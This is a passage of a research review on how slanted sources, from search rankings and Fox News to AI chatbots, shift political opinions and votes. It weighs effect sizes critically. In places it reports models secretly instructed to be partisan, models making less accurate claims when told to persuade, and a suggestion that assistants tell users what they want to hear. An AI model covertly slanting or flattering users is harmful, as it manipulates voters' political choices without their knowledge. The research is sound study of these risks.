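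A mixture of strongly slanted answers also differs from a single mildly slanted answer. Independent raters scored the bias of the spoken answers at about 3.3 out of 5. Swapping the names changed the facts that participants heard, so the two versions were unlikely to both be accurate. Participants' average familiarity was barely above the minimum of 1, so they had almost nothing else to base a choice on. Answers that differ only in the order of their facts, like the two about the minimum wage, give a reader far less reason to change sides.

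### From one search to an electorate

Most of the ranking experiments isolate the effect of slant by comparing a biased order with a neutral order of the same pages, but applying the result to real voters is harder.

Biased rankings had much less effect on people who already knew the candidates. In the US online experiment, the VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew them well. The drop from 18.6 points in that experiment to 3.6 in India fits this pattern, although the country, the candidates and the pages also changed. The Indian figure is the better starting point for a presidential or Senate race. The 18.6-point figure may be closer for a judicial race in which voters recognise neither name.

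The bias in the experiments was also close to the maximum. Even when it was masked, five of the six results on the first page favoured the same candidate. If the effect is proportional to the bias, a source with a tenth of the slant would move people who know the candidates by about 0.4 points and people who do not by about 1.9. Epstein and Robertson tested only neutral and heavily biased rankings, so the main evidence for this scaling is the masked answers in the Alexa simulation.

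Participants searched because the researchers had asked them to, and many were paid. Outside an experiment, a voter might not look up the candidates at all, or might check a newspaper afterwards. In the 2017 experiments, participants could not change the search query. The Indian voters were exposed to the competing messages of a real campaign, but they spent an average of less than five minutes on the mock search engine and answered the voting question again immediately afterwards.

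No experiment in the 2015 paper measured preferences again later. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect may be transient and that laboratory changes in attitude sometimes last only hours, but they speculate that hundreds of biased searches over a campaign would make the new preferences stronger and more stable. Their data do not show which would happen. The experiments also do not show whether any real search engine favours a candidate, because the researchers made the biased rankings themselves.

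### Epstein's claims about real elections

Epstein has nevertheless made very large claims about Google. In *America's Digital Shield*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Epstein (2023) states that Google alone shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016 and could shift 6.4 to 25.5 million in 2024. In testimony the next year under the same title, Epstein (2024) added that Google had flipped hundreds of elections, including the 2020 presidential election.

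The Columbian's *Global monitoring group to target bias in search engines* reports that, for the 2016 claim, Epstein's team recruited 95 people in 24 states and captured more than 13,000 sets of search rankings, along with the 98,000 pages they linked to. Epstein concluded that the rankings favoured Clinton, and used a computational model to estimate how many votes this bias shifted. An expert whom PolitiFact consulted said that Epstein's white paper does not explain the model well enough to judge whether its estimate is valid.

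The answer bot paper makes a calculation of this kind for 150 million voters, assuming that 10% are undecided and rely on computers for answers, and that the VMP is 39%. Half of 39% is 19.5 points, which gives about 2.9 million switched votes and changes the margin by 5.8 million. The arithmetic is correct, but the 39% comes from people who did not know the candidates and read a box telling them which one was better. Replacing the 19.5 points with the 3.6 points from India gives about 540,000 switched votes. Even this lower figure assumes that every undecided voter sees heavily biased results and that the effect lasts until the election.

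Google rejects the claims. Communications of the ACM's *Search Engine Agendas* quotes Amit Singhal, then head of Google's search division, as saying that the company had "never ever re-ranked search results on any topic (including elections)" to manipulate users, and made no ranking changes specific to elections or candidates. After President Trump repeated the claim about 2016, a Google spokesman told PolitiFact that it was inaccurate and had been "debunked since it was made". Google's denial concerns deliberate manipulation, but a ranking can also favour one side unintentionally.

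Epstein has sometimes distinguished bias from deliberate manipulation. He conceded to Communications of the ACM that there was no evidence of any search company trying to manipulate election rankings. According to Salon, he told CNN in 2019, "I don’t have any evidence that Google manipulated anything", and said he had only evidence of bias. He was much less careful in his 2023 testimony, where he accused Google of using "subliminal techniques" to shift votes and cited leaked emails. According to the answer bot paper, employees discussed in those emails using short-lived content to change views of Trump's 2017 travel ban. Google replied that it never implemented the proposed changes to search results, according to a newspaper headline in that paper's references.

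Critics have also made weak arguments. Clinton dismissed the 2016 study as based on 21 undecided voters, but The Daily Signal points out that it had 95 participants, of whom 21 were undecided. The participants supplied search rankings, while the evidence that rankings change preferences came from experiments with thousands of other people. The small panel does limit how well the recorded rankings represent what the whole country saw. Epstein also told The Daily Signal that the number of votes shifted could be from 2.6 to 10.4 million, depending on how aggressively Google used its techniques, but he had no evidence of that behaviour.

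Independent audits of Google's results give little support for figures of this size. *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* collected what participants saw for political searches in the month after Trump's 2017 inauguration. It found significant differences in the make-up and personalisation of the results, but these don't show that the results favoured one party, let alone changed votes. Epstein and colleagues cite a 2019 audit that found a liberal bias in Google's news boxes, but they acknowledge that the cause might be either the algorithm or a greater number of left-leaning news stories. If the cause was the number of stories, the boxes would lean left of the midpoint between the parties but still reflect the available news.

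## What slanted news did to votes

The search experiments recorded what people said they would do, minutes after a single search. Economists have studied the votes people cast after years of exposure to slanted news. Their main difficulty is that viewers choose their own news. In the audience survey that DellaVigna and Kaplan used, 37.5% of people who had watched Fox News in the past week were Republicans, compared with 26.2% of everyone else. Fox may have persuaded some viewers to become Republicans, or Republicans may have preferred to watch Fox. To separate these two effects, economists rely mostly on natural experiments, in which some accident changed what people watched or read.

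### The arrival of Fox News

Fox News launched in October 1996, a month before a presidential election. Most cable companies were local monopolies with limited channel space, so adding Fox often meant dropping another channel. Whether a town had Fox News by the 2000 election depended heavily on which company served it. TCI signed with Fox early, and by November 2000 the company that had bought TCI carried the channel in 32.5% of its towns. Adelphia, which signed late, carried it in 7.5% of its towns.

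DellaVigna and Kaplan collected election results and cable listings for 9,256 towns in 28 states. They compared the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 1996 and 2000 in towns with and without Fox. Before any adjustment, the change was 0.25 percentage points lower in the Fox towns, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the Fox towns were more than twice as large as the others and differed in other ways too. Adjusting for census characteristics changed the estimate to a gain of 0.27 points, and adjusting for the size of the cable system as well raised it to 0.8. Comparing only towns in the same congressional district gave 0.42 points (95% interval 0.12 to 0.72), and comparing only towns in the same county gave 0.69 (0.41 to 0.97). The published range of 0.4 to 0.7 points comes from these last two estimates.

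Because the estimate changes sign depending on the controls, it needs further support, which DellaVigna and Kaplan sought in placebo tests. Fox could not have affected votes before it existed, and they found no significant link between having the channel in 2000 and changes in the vote from 1988 to 1992 or from 1992 to 1996. These two tests are weak because their margins of error are about as large as the effect. A third, more precise test uses towns that got Fox between 2000 and 2003. These towns should not have moved towards the Republicans before 2000, and the estimate for them is −0.01 points, give or take 0.24.

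An earlier draft of the paper found no effect. It gave every town equal weight, covered only 24 states, and included 546 towns that had Fox in only some areas or had unreliable voting data. The later changes are easy to defend, although DellaVigna and Kaplan made them after seeing the null result. Weighting by votes gives the effect on the average voter, and bad data tends to hide effects.

The most serious objection concerns the cable listings. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, checked them against data from Nielsen, the audience measurement company. Nearly 40% of the places that DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox on cable in 2000 actually had it, and 25% had had it since 1998. Random errors would make the towns with and without Fox look more alike and so understate the effect, but errors that were more common in some kinds of town could bias the result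 in either direction. Using the better data, Martin and Yurukoglu updated the estimate to 0.26 to 0.36 points, which they consider consistent with their own national estimate of 0.46. The direction of the effect therefore looks fairly secure, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about two.

Even a small effect could have mattered in the 2000 presidential election. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate, using the midpoint of their range, that Fox News moved 10,757 votes in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537.

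Fox also raised the Republican share in Senate races by about 0.7 points, although it hardly mentioned most of the candidates. It seems to have shifted viewers' general political leaning, not only their opinion of Bush. If an assistant's slant worked the same way, its answers about immigration or taxes could affect races the user never asked about, and an estimate that counted only answers about a particular race would miss part of the effect.

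### From vote shares to a persuasion rate

Most people in a Fox town did not watch Fox, so the effect on those who did must have been larger than 0.4 to 0.7 points. DellaVigna and Kaplan converted the town-level effect into an effect on viewers using a version of the persuasion rate that accounts for non-voters. With the turnout and party shares in their data, this rate equals the Republican gain in Fox towns divided by the increase in the share of people who watched Fox, times 1.02.

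The result depends on who counts as a viewer. The stricter measure, from a week-long diary, counts only people who watched at least one full half-hour block. The looser one counts everyone who recalled watching in the past seven days. DellaVigna and Kaplan could match only the diary measure to enough towns, so they estimated the recall measure by multiplying the diary figure by 3.43, the ratio of CNN's recall audience to its diary audience.

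| Towns compared | Republican gain | Extra viewers (diary) | Extra viewers (recall) | Persuasion rate (diary) | Persuasion rate (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the same congressional district | 0.42 points | 3.7% | 12.7% | 11.6% | 3.4% |
| In the same county | 0.69 points | 2.5% | 8.6% | 28.3% | 8.3% |

The published paper gives the full range of 3% to 28%. The abstract of DellaVigna and Kaplan's 2006 working paper gives only the recall figures, 3% to 8%, although its introduction notes that other audience measures imply rates of up to 30%. Both versions have the same estimated effect on votes. The published range is wider because it includes the diary measure, under which the same votes come from fewer than a third as many viewers.

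Even the recall figures depend on a rough conversion. Fox's recall audience was about 4.7 times its diary audience, and using that ratio instead of CNN's would lower the range to about 2.5% to 6%. The audience data also came from only 568 towns, so chance error is large. The 95% interval around the 28% estimate runs from about 8% to 48%.

The diary is the better measure of viewing if ten minutes of Fox has no effect on anyone. Otherwise, the recall measure is better. An estimate of a population shift should use the same definition of exposure throughout, because multiplying a persuasion rate based on the diary by an audience based on recall would overstate the shift more than threefold. The same mistake is easy to make with assistants, since survey estimates of the share of adults who use AI for election information range from 8% to 40%.

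### Channel numbers as a source of chance

By 2002 the great majority of cable subscribers could get Fox, so few places without it were left for comparison. Martin and Yurukoglu instead used the channel's number, which was also a matter of chance. People looking for something to watch tend to start among the low numbers, where the popular older channels are, and are more likely to stop at channel 25 than at channel 65. Cable systems often gave a new channel the next free number, so its number depended on when the cable company finished its negotiations and when it upgraded its equipment.

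Economists call such a variable an instrument. A valid instrument changes how much people watch but affects their votes only through what they watch. Dividing its effect on votes by its effect on viewing then gives the effect of viewing on votes:

effect of one extra minute = (change in vote share per channel number) / (change in minutes watched per channel number)

Each step up in Fox's channel number reduced average viewing by 0.174 minutes a week and reduced the vote share of John McCain, the Republican candidate in 2008, by 0.027 percentage points. The ratio of these effects implies that each extra minute a week raised his share by about 0.16 points, or 0.12 points after adjusting for Fox viewing by satellite subscribers in the same area. A typical difference in channel number (one standard deviation, or about 14 places) changed viewing by 2.5 minutes a week, which at 0.12 points a minute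 is 0.3 points of vote share (95% interval about 0.01 to 0.6).

The instrument would fail if cable companies gave Fox low numbers in conservative areas. Martin and Yurukoglu found no sign of this. Fox's number was unrelated to an area's vote or campaign donations in 1996, and it was slightly higher than average where demographics predicted a large Fox audience. Satellite subscribers see a national line-up, so the local cable number should not affect their viewing. Each step up in the number reduced Fox viewing by 0.26 minutes a week in cable homes. In satellite homes the reduction was 0.05 minutes, which could be due to chance.

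The instrument's main weakness is imprecision. When Martin and Yurukoglu compared only areas within the same county, they got a similar estimate, but its confidence interval included zero. They also found no clear effect of watching MSNBC, which had moved left by 2008 but had a much smaller audience.

The 2.5 minutes is an average over all households in an area, most of which probably did not change what they watched. If one household in 24 watched an extra hour a week and the rest watched no more than before, the average increase would be 2.5 minutes. The result therefore does not show that 2.5 minutes of slanted news a week changes anyone's vote. The result also describes people who watch whatever they come across first. Martin and Yurukoglu suspect that such people have weaker political attachments than most viewers, which would make them easier to persuade.

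### A model of viewers who choose their news

To estimate what Fox did to the whole country, Martin and Yurukoglu built a model in which people choose slanted news and the news then changes them. Each voter has a position on a left-right scale, and so does each channel. Voters are more likely to watch channels close to their own position. Over a year, what they watch pulls them towards it:

new position = (old position + ρ × sum of (hours × channel's position)) / (1 + ρ × sum of hours) + random change

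The sums run over the channels a voter watches, and hours are measured per week. The estimate of ρ is 0.052, so someone who watches one channel for an hour a week moves 0.052/1.052, or about 5%, of the way towards its position in a year. After four years they would be about 18% of the way there if nothing else changed their views. In the model, everyone to the right of a cut-off point on election day votes Republican.

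Martin and Yurukoglu chose values for ρ and the other parameters so that regressions on the simulated voters matched those on real data as closely as possible. They then removed Fox from every cable system, left it on satellite, and ran the simulation again. The Republican vote share fell by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 points in 2004 and 6.34 points in 2008. The effect grew because Fox's audience roughly doubled over the period and its slant moved to the right.

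The figure for 2000 is credible because the comparison of towns gives a similar result. The one for 2008 is much harder to believe. A 6.34-point change in vote share changes the margin by nearly 13 points, which implies that without Fox, Barack Obama would have won by about 20 points instead of seven. Too few places lacked Fox by then to check the prediction against them, and it depends heavily on the model's assumptions. For instance, the model assumes that no viewer watches a slanted channel, dislikes it and moves the other way.

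Martin and Yurukoglu ran two other simulations that are more relevant to assistants than the removal of Fox. In the first, viewers preferred like-minded news, and the electorate began to split into two camps over ten years. In the second, viewers chose channels regardless of politics, and the electorate stayed together but shifted to the right as a whole, because Fox was further from the centre than its competitors. People who choose an assistant for meal planning or job hunting are closer to the second case.

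In the other simulation, each channel chose its slant to help one party as much as possible. CNN could have moved the 2008 vote share by 18.6 points, more than any other single channel, compared with 15.7 for Fox. A single owner of all three channels could have moved it by 28.9. These numbers are as doubtful as the 6.34, but the order makes sense. CNN had a large audience with broad appeal, whereas Fox had already gained nearly all the Republican votes it could. A popular assistant with users in both parties resembles CNN in this respect.

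The model's results also suggest that counting phrases can understate a slant. Judged by the phrases it broadcast, Fox in 2008 was closer to the centre than the median Republican in Congress. But the model could explain Fox's audience and effects only if Fox was to the right of the median Republican voter. Phrase counts miss some kinds of slant, such as playing a clip of an opponent's speech to mock it.

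### A banned phrase

Fox's slant was strong and obvious. A smaller change came in April 2013, when the Associated Press (AP) banned the term "illegal immigrant", which it had previously recommended. The AP is a news agency whose articles many US outlets reprint. In *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, Djourelova (2023) used the ban to study the effect of a single politically charged term. The term almost disappeared from AP articles, but the amount of immigration coverage, its tone and its other partisan language did not change.

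Some local newspapers reprint far more AP material than others. Djourelova used a large election survey to compare opinions before and after the ban in counties whose newspapers relied on AP to different degrees. According to the American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023), each standard deviation of additional reliance on AP was associated with a fall of 0.8 percentage points in support for increasing border security. That is about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats on the question.

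Djourelova also ran checks much like the Fox placebo tests. Reliance on Reuters, which changed its language only in 2014 and less abruptly, had no such effect. Opinions on healthcare and gay marriage did not shift either, but opinions on several other immigration policies did. The change was concentrated among moderates in places with few immigrants. An earlier version of the paper, *Media Persuasion through Slanted Language* (Djourelova, 2020), attributes it to frequent readers.

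The comparison is not randomised, so other events may have affected opinion differently in counties that relied on AP. The checks make this less likely, because such events would have had to change views on immigration but not on other subjects.

The change in wording may also have been too small to explain the result. In the paper's *Online Appendix* (Djourelova, 2023), only about 4% of the articles about immigrants in daily newspapers came from AP. But across all articles about immigrants in these newspapers, the share that used "illegal immigrant" fell from 30% before the ban to 16% after it. Some of that fall would have happened without the ban, but the 2020 version estimates that articles with the term fell by 28% in outlets that relied on AP, relative to other outlets. Survey experiments that swap "illegal" for "undocumented" have sometimes found little effect on policy views. Repetition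 over months or years might have an effect that a single reading does not, but the study cannot separate repetition from other explanations.

### Free newspapers and paid viewers

Two studies assigned people to news sources at random. In one, Gerber and colleagues gave people in Virginia free subscriptions to the Washington Post or the Washington Times, whose slants were visible but not extreme. On one day in October 2005, the Times ran the front-page headline "No tears for Saddam in Iraq", while the Post ran "Iraqis Say Airstrikes Kill Many Civilians". Despite their different slants, both papers moved votes towards the Democrat.

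The main objection to the experiment is its small sample. The researchers randomised 3,347 households, but 1,081 people answered the survey after the election, and only 718 of them said whom they had voted for. With non-voters included, receiving the Post raised the share who voted Democratic by 7.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 14.

Another problem is that many people seem not to have read the free paper. The Post subscription raised the share who said they read a newspaper several times a week by only 8.9 points. If these new regular readers produced the whole 7.2-point effect, about 80% of them (7.2/8.9) would have had to change their vote, which is not believable. Occasional readers may account for some of the effect, and some people may not have counted a free trial when they reported their reading. But the true effect is probably well below 7.2 points. The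 subscriptions also had no measurable effect on how well people answered factual questions about the news.

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla addressed the problem of attention by paying regular Fox viewers to watch CNN. They randomised what this partisan audience watched, and the viewers' beliefs about current events and some of their political attitudes changed. But the study measured the effect of a source these viewers would normally avoid, at the amount they watched when paid. People who use an AI assistant have chosen it, so they may trust it more, but they spend much less time on its political answers than these viewers spent on CNN.

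### Applying the results to assistants

Unlike the search experiments, the news studies measure real votes after long exposure. They show that a slanted source can shift an electorate by a few tenths of a point over one election cycle, even when most people never use it. It is therefore hard to argue that voters always see through slant or that competing sources always cancel it. Competition does seem to weaken the effect, since DellaVigna and Kaplan found that every ten additional cable channels reduced the Fox effect by 0.13 to 0.19 points.

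These figures do not transfer directly to AI assistants. Most compare a slanted source with its absence, not with a neutral source. Fox also chose which topics to cover, and DellaVigna and Kaplan could not tell whether its effect came from slanted reporting or from attention to subjects that favour Republicans, such as national security. An assistant mostly answers users' questions, so it has less scope to influence users through its choice of topics.

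The amount of exposure differs greatly too. In the years that Martin and Yurukoglu studied, average Fox viewing was about an hour a week across the whole population. Many people watched none, so regular viewers watched much more. Someone who has four five-minute conversations about an election over eight weeks averages 2.5 minutes a week. This matches the 2.5 minutes in the channel-number study only by coincidence, and it does not justify using that study's 0.3 points here, because Fox kept its channel number for years and its slant was far stronger. Five minutes on a question about one's own ballot may also have more influence than five minutes of background television.

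Most viewers knew which side Fox was on, and this matters because people can discount a slant they recognise. The working paper includes a model of a rational voter who gradually learns a source's slant from its reports. In a simplified form, the part of the slant that the voter has not yet learned to subtract is

remaining slant = p / (p + T)

where T is the number of reports the voter has seen and p is the number of reports that would carry as much weight as the voter's initial belief about the source. Suppose a voter starts out believing that a source is neutral, and this belief is worth ten reports. After 500 reports only 2% of the slant remains, but after four it is still 71%. People who rarely ask an assistant about politics would therefore have little chance to learn its slant, even if they were perfectly rational.

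Real viewers probably discount slanted news less than the model's rational voter does. If viewers were learning to correct for Fox's slant, the Fox effect should have shrunk between 2000 and 2004. It did not, although growth in the audience could have hidden a decline. If people did not fully discount an openly conservative channel, they have even less reason to discount an assistant that presents itself as neutral, though a slight slant also gives them less to discount.

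Fox also broadcast the same programme to everyone, whereas an assistant's slant can vary with the question, its wording and the user's politics. Rivals can answer a broadcast because it is public, but usually only the user sees a chatbot's reply. The AP ban is the closest of these cases to a default slant, because it changed wording and most readers had no reason to notice. But those readers could see the new wording in article after article, while someone who asks an assistant about an election may see only a handful of answers before voting.

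## What one conversation with a slanted assistant does

If a voter gets only a handful of political answers before an election, the effect of slant depends on how far each answer shifts their views. Researchers have run many experiments in which people talk to a language model once and report their opinions before and after. In most, researchers told the model to persuade the person. In a few they gave it a partisan bias and hid this from participants, and in fewer still they let it answer as it normally would. Only the last group tests default slant directly, but the evidence on instructed persuasion is much stronger, so an estimate could start there and scale the results down.

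### Assistants told to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report the experiment with 76,977 participants in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The researchers had assigned the model a side to argue from a politically balanced list of 707 positions. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants moved 11.8 points towards the model's side after talking to a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and 8.6 points after talking to an older version. The average across all set-ups was 9.4 points.

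These are points on a rating scale, though the paper calls them percentage points. Someone who moves from 30 to 40 still disagrees with the statement, so an average shift of ten points does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. The model had more effect on opponents of its candidate, and *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot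 measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shifts reached double digits. Voters' greater familiarity with the candidates probably explains much of the difference, as familiarity did with search rankings.

In the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee objected that a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little. Lin and colleagues also asked participants whom they would vote for, which is a better test. People who talked to the pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than people who talked to the pro-Trump model. The equivalent figures were 8.4 points for Mark Carney in Canada's 2025 election and 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski in Poland's. Because these figures compare two models with opposite slants, the effect of either model compared with a neutral one would be roughly half as large.

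*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments comparing models with human persuaders among more than 10,400 Americans. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to some participants that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or an unrelated video. The chatbot raised an index of support for immigrants by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher raised it by 0.349. After five weeks the effects were 0.206 and 0.196, a little over half their original size, though about a third of the participants did not answer the later survey. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be human or identified itself as an AI.

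The second experiment replaced the teacher with real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements and covered transgender rights and the minimum wage as well as immigration. The chatbot, now Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was no more persuasive than the advertisements, and on the five-point scale it did slightly worse.

Survey experiments may show much larger effects than occur in real life. In the benchmark described below, a campaign advertisement raised support for the college policy by 13.5 percentage points among people who watched it in a survey. Yet Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point. Part of the gap arises because an opinion about college fees is easier to change than a vote. But viewers at home can also ignore an advertisement, forget it or see the other side's, and assistant users can do the same with an answer.

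### What made the conversations persuasive

Facts seem to matter more than psychological technique. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies, such as storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points in total.

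In Lin and colleagues' Canadian experiment, the pro-Poilievre model raised the share of participants who would vote for Pierre Poilievre by 7.2 points. When the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence, the gain was 2.5 points.

When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. But the inaccurate claims probably did not cause the extra persuasion, because telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. An assistant that answers a political question with many accurate facts, most of which favour one side, is therefore already doing much of what persuaded people in these experiments.

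A single answer from an assistant may have well over half the effect of a longer conversation. In the same study, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a full conversation moved them by 2.9 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 12.8 percentage points in their first experiment and 19.7 in their second. The fact-based strategy was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst of eight at getting signatures.

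### How persuasive newer models are

Newer models persuade better than advertisements, which earlier models only matched. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. In the first of two experiments, four models raised support for the college policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. When the models argued against a higher minimum wage, they raised opposition by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the advertisement blank, so the researchers took its effect from their earlier study and adjusted for differences between the samples.

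In the second experiment, the models always argued against the participant's existing view. Compared with the control condition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who took its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. All four had larger effects when they argued for the liberal position. The models may argue the liberal side better, or the participants who heard liberal arguments, all of whom had started out opposed to the policies, may have been easier to persuade.

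The benchmark results also suggest that using facts may not always make a model more persuasive. The same instruction to use information slightly increased the persuasive effect of Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0 points. Across conversations, citing sources and numbers was almost unrelated to persuasion, while suggesting a concrete action was strongly related to it. These correlations may be misleading, because a model is more likely to suggest an action to someone who already seems convinced.

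*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions.

These findings suggest that results from 2024 models could understate how far a given slant would move users today, if the skills that make a model good at arguing a case also make its ordinary answers more convincing. They do not show that assistants have become more slanted.

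### A hidden partisan bias

A model can also be biased without openly trying to persuade. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) secretly instructed a model to respond with a liberal or a conservative bias. A control version responded as a "neutral" American. About 150 Democrats and 150 Republicans each exchanged at least three messages with the model in each of two tasks.

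In the first task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. One topic was usually popular with conservatives and the other with liberals. Participants mostly used the assistant like a search engine, and about 81% began with a question such as what the topic was. The table converts the paper's coefficients into odds ratios. A value of 2 means the biased assistant doubled the odds of a more conservative shift in opinion compared with the neutral one, and a value of 0.5 means it halved them.

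| Topic usually favoured by | Participants | Liberal assistant | Conservative assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Democrats | 0.43 | 2.7 |
| Conservatives | Republicans | 0.45 | 1.2 (not significant) |
| Liberals | Democrats | 1.0 (not significant) | 4.2 |
| Liberals | Republicans | 1.2 (not significant) | 4.1 |

Party loyalty did little to stop people from moving toward the assistant's slant. The conservative assistant moved Democrats to the right on both topics, and the liberal one moved Republicans to the left on the conservative topic. The liberal assistant had no extra effect on the liberal topic because the neutral assistant had already moved both parties to the left. If the comparison group had used no assistant, that shift would have looked like an effect of bias.

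In the second task, participants acted as a mayor and divided spare money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They submitted a plan, got the model's feedback, discussed it and submitted a final plan. Democrats with the conservative assistant moved about 8.4% of the budget from education and welfare to safety and veterans. Republicans with the liberal assistant moved the same amount the other way. The paper's confidence intervals for these changes are often only 0.2 points either way, which looks too narrow for groups of about 50 people. However, most of the differences from the control group were significant in separate tests.

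This task probably shows more influence than a typical political question would. Nearly half the participants asked the model for its opinion of their plan, and a made-up city budget is easier to change than a vote.

About two thirds of the people who had a biased assistant recognised the bias, but their opinions shifted about as much as those of people who did not. Participants who said they knew more about AI than average shifted less in some comparisons. Both results are uncertain because the sample was small and people who noticed the bias may have differed in other ways from people who missed it.

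The biased versions used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one, but framed the issues differently. An ordinary slanted assistant may also do this, describing immigration mainly in terms of crime or mainly in terms of fairness without ever arguing for a side. The biased versions lean further, though, because the researchers told them to be partisan.

### Assistants left to answer as usual

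In a few experiments, researchers did not tell the assistant to favor a side. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, asked 935 registered US voters to discuss the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

The 3.9-point increase in the margin equals about 2 points of vote share, or a net change of about 18 people in a sample of 935, if voters switched directly from one candidate to the other. The increase was measured from before the conversation to after it, not against a neutral assistant, so some of it may have come from accurate information that a neutral assistant would also have supplied.

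Aldahoul and colleagues tested assistants that people used to get information about political issues. The largest shift they found towards the assistant's position was 5 percentage points, and the typical shift was smaller. They had expected smaller effects on people who followed the news, cared about politics or knew language models well, but found no such differences. This suggests that slant can affect people who ask assistants about politics even if they are well informed.

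Writing assistants also influence users by offering words that users may adopt as their own. The experiment that found a 13-point shift in beliefs about social media used deliberately biased suggestions, so it is closer to Fisher and colleagues' experiment than to a test of default slant. Fisher and colleagues also report that some studies of automatic text suggestions find an influence and others do not.

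Opinion can also change for good reasons, and *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether assistants change it the way careful discussion does. The standard for comparison was the deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together to discuss the issue and question experts, and then survey them again. The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four such polls and had 4,088 Americans discuss them with one of six assistants, except for a control group of a quarter of the participants, who talked about travel instead.

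The assistants tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the deliberative polls had. This pattern was statistically significant for both US political issues and AI policy questions, and it did not appear in the control group, so a shift after a conversation is not necessarily harm done by slant. But the assistants could match the polls' direction across many proposals and still be slanted on individual ones, and the polls' own briefing materials could lean to one side.

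Individual answers about US political issues changed by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10, counting moves in either direction. If half of the participants moved up a point and half moved down a point, this average would be 1 even though average opinion had not changed. The figure also includes the ordinary inconsistency of people who answer the same question twice. Only the net shift on each proposal is relevant to the effect of slant.

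Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences in how the six assistants, which included GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, moved people's opinions. The assistants may have leaned the same way, or the information they had in common may have mattered more than their slant. But the experiment had only about 43 people for each combination of assistant and topic, so it could easily have missed modest differences.

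Across all the proposals, deliberation in the polls narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, but conversations with the assistants left it practically unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this may be because assistants tell users what they want to hear, though they did not test this explanation.

### Warning users about bias

Warning people that an assistant is politically biased weakens its influence but leaves most of it intact. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on at least one question, such as whether rent control is beneficial or tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to persuade them of the economists' view in three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT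 had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the light warning and 0.86 after the strong one, so the warnings reduced the effect by 23% and 28%. The strong warning cut the share of people who fully reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. Participants who had read it also wrote more and argued back more.

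This seems to contradict Fisher and colleagues, who found that noticing the bias gave participants little protection, but both results can be right. DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned the warning at random, gave it before the conversation, and said that the bias was against the reader's own party. Fisher and colleagues asked about bias only afterwards, and their sample may have been too small to detect a reduction of a quarter. Epstein's banner above biased search results had a larger effect, cutting the shift by almost half, perhaps because it named the candidate the results favoured.

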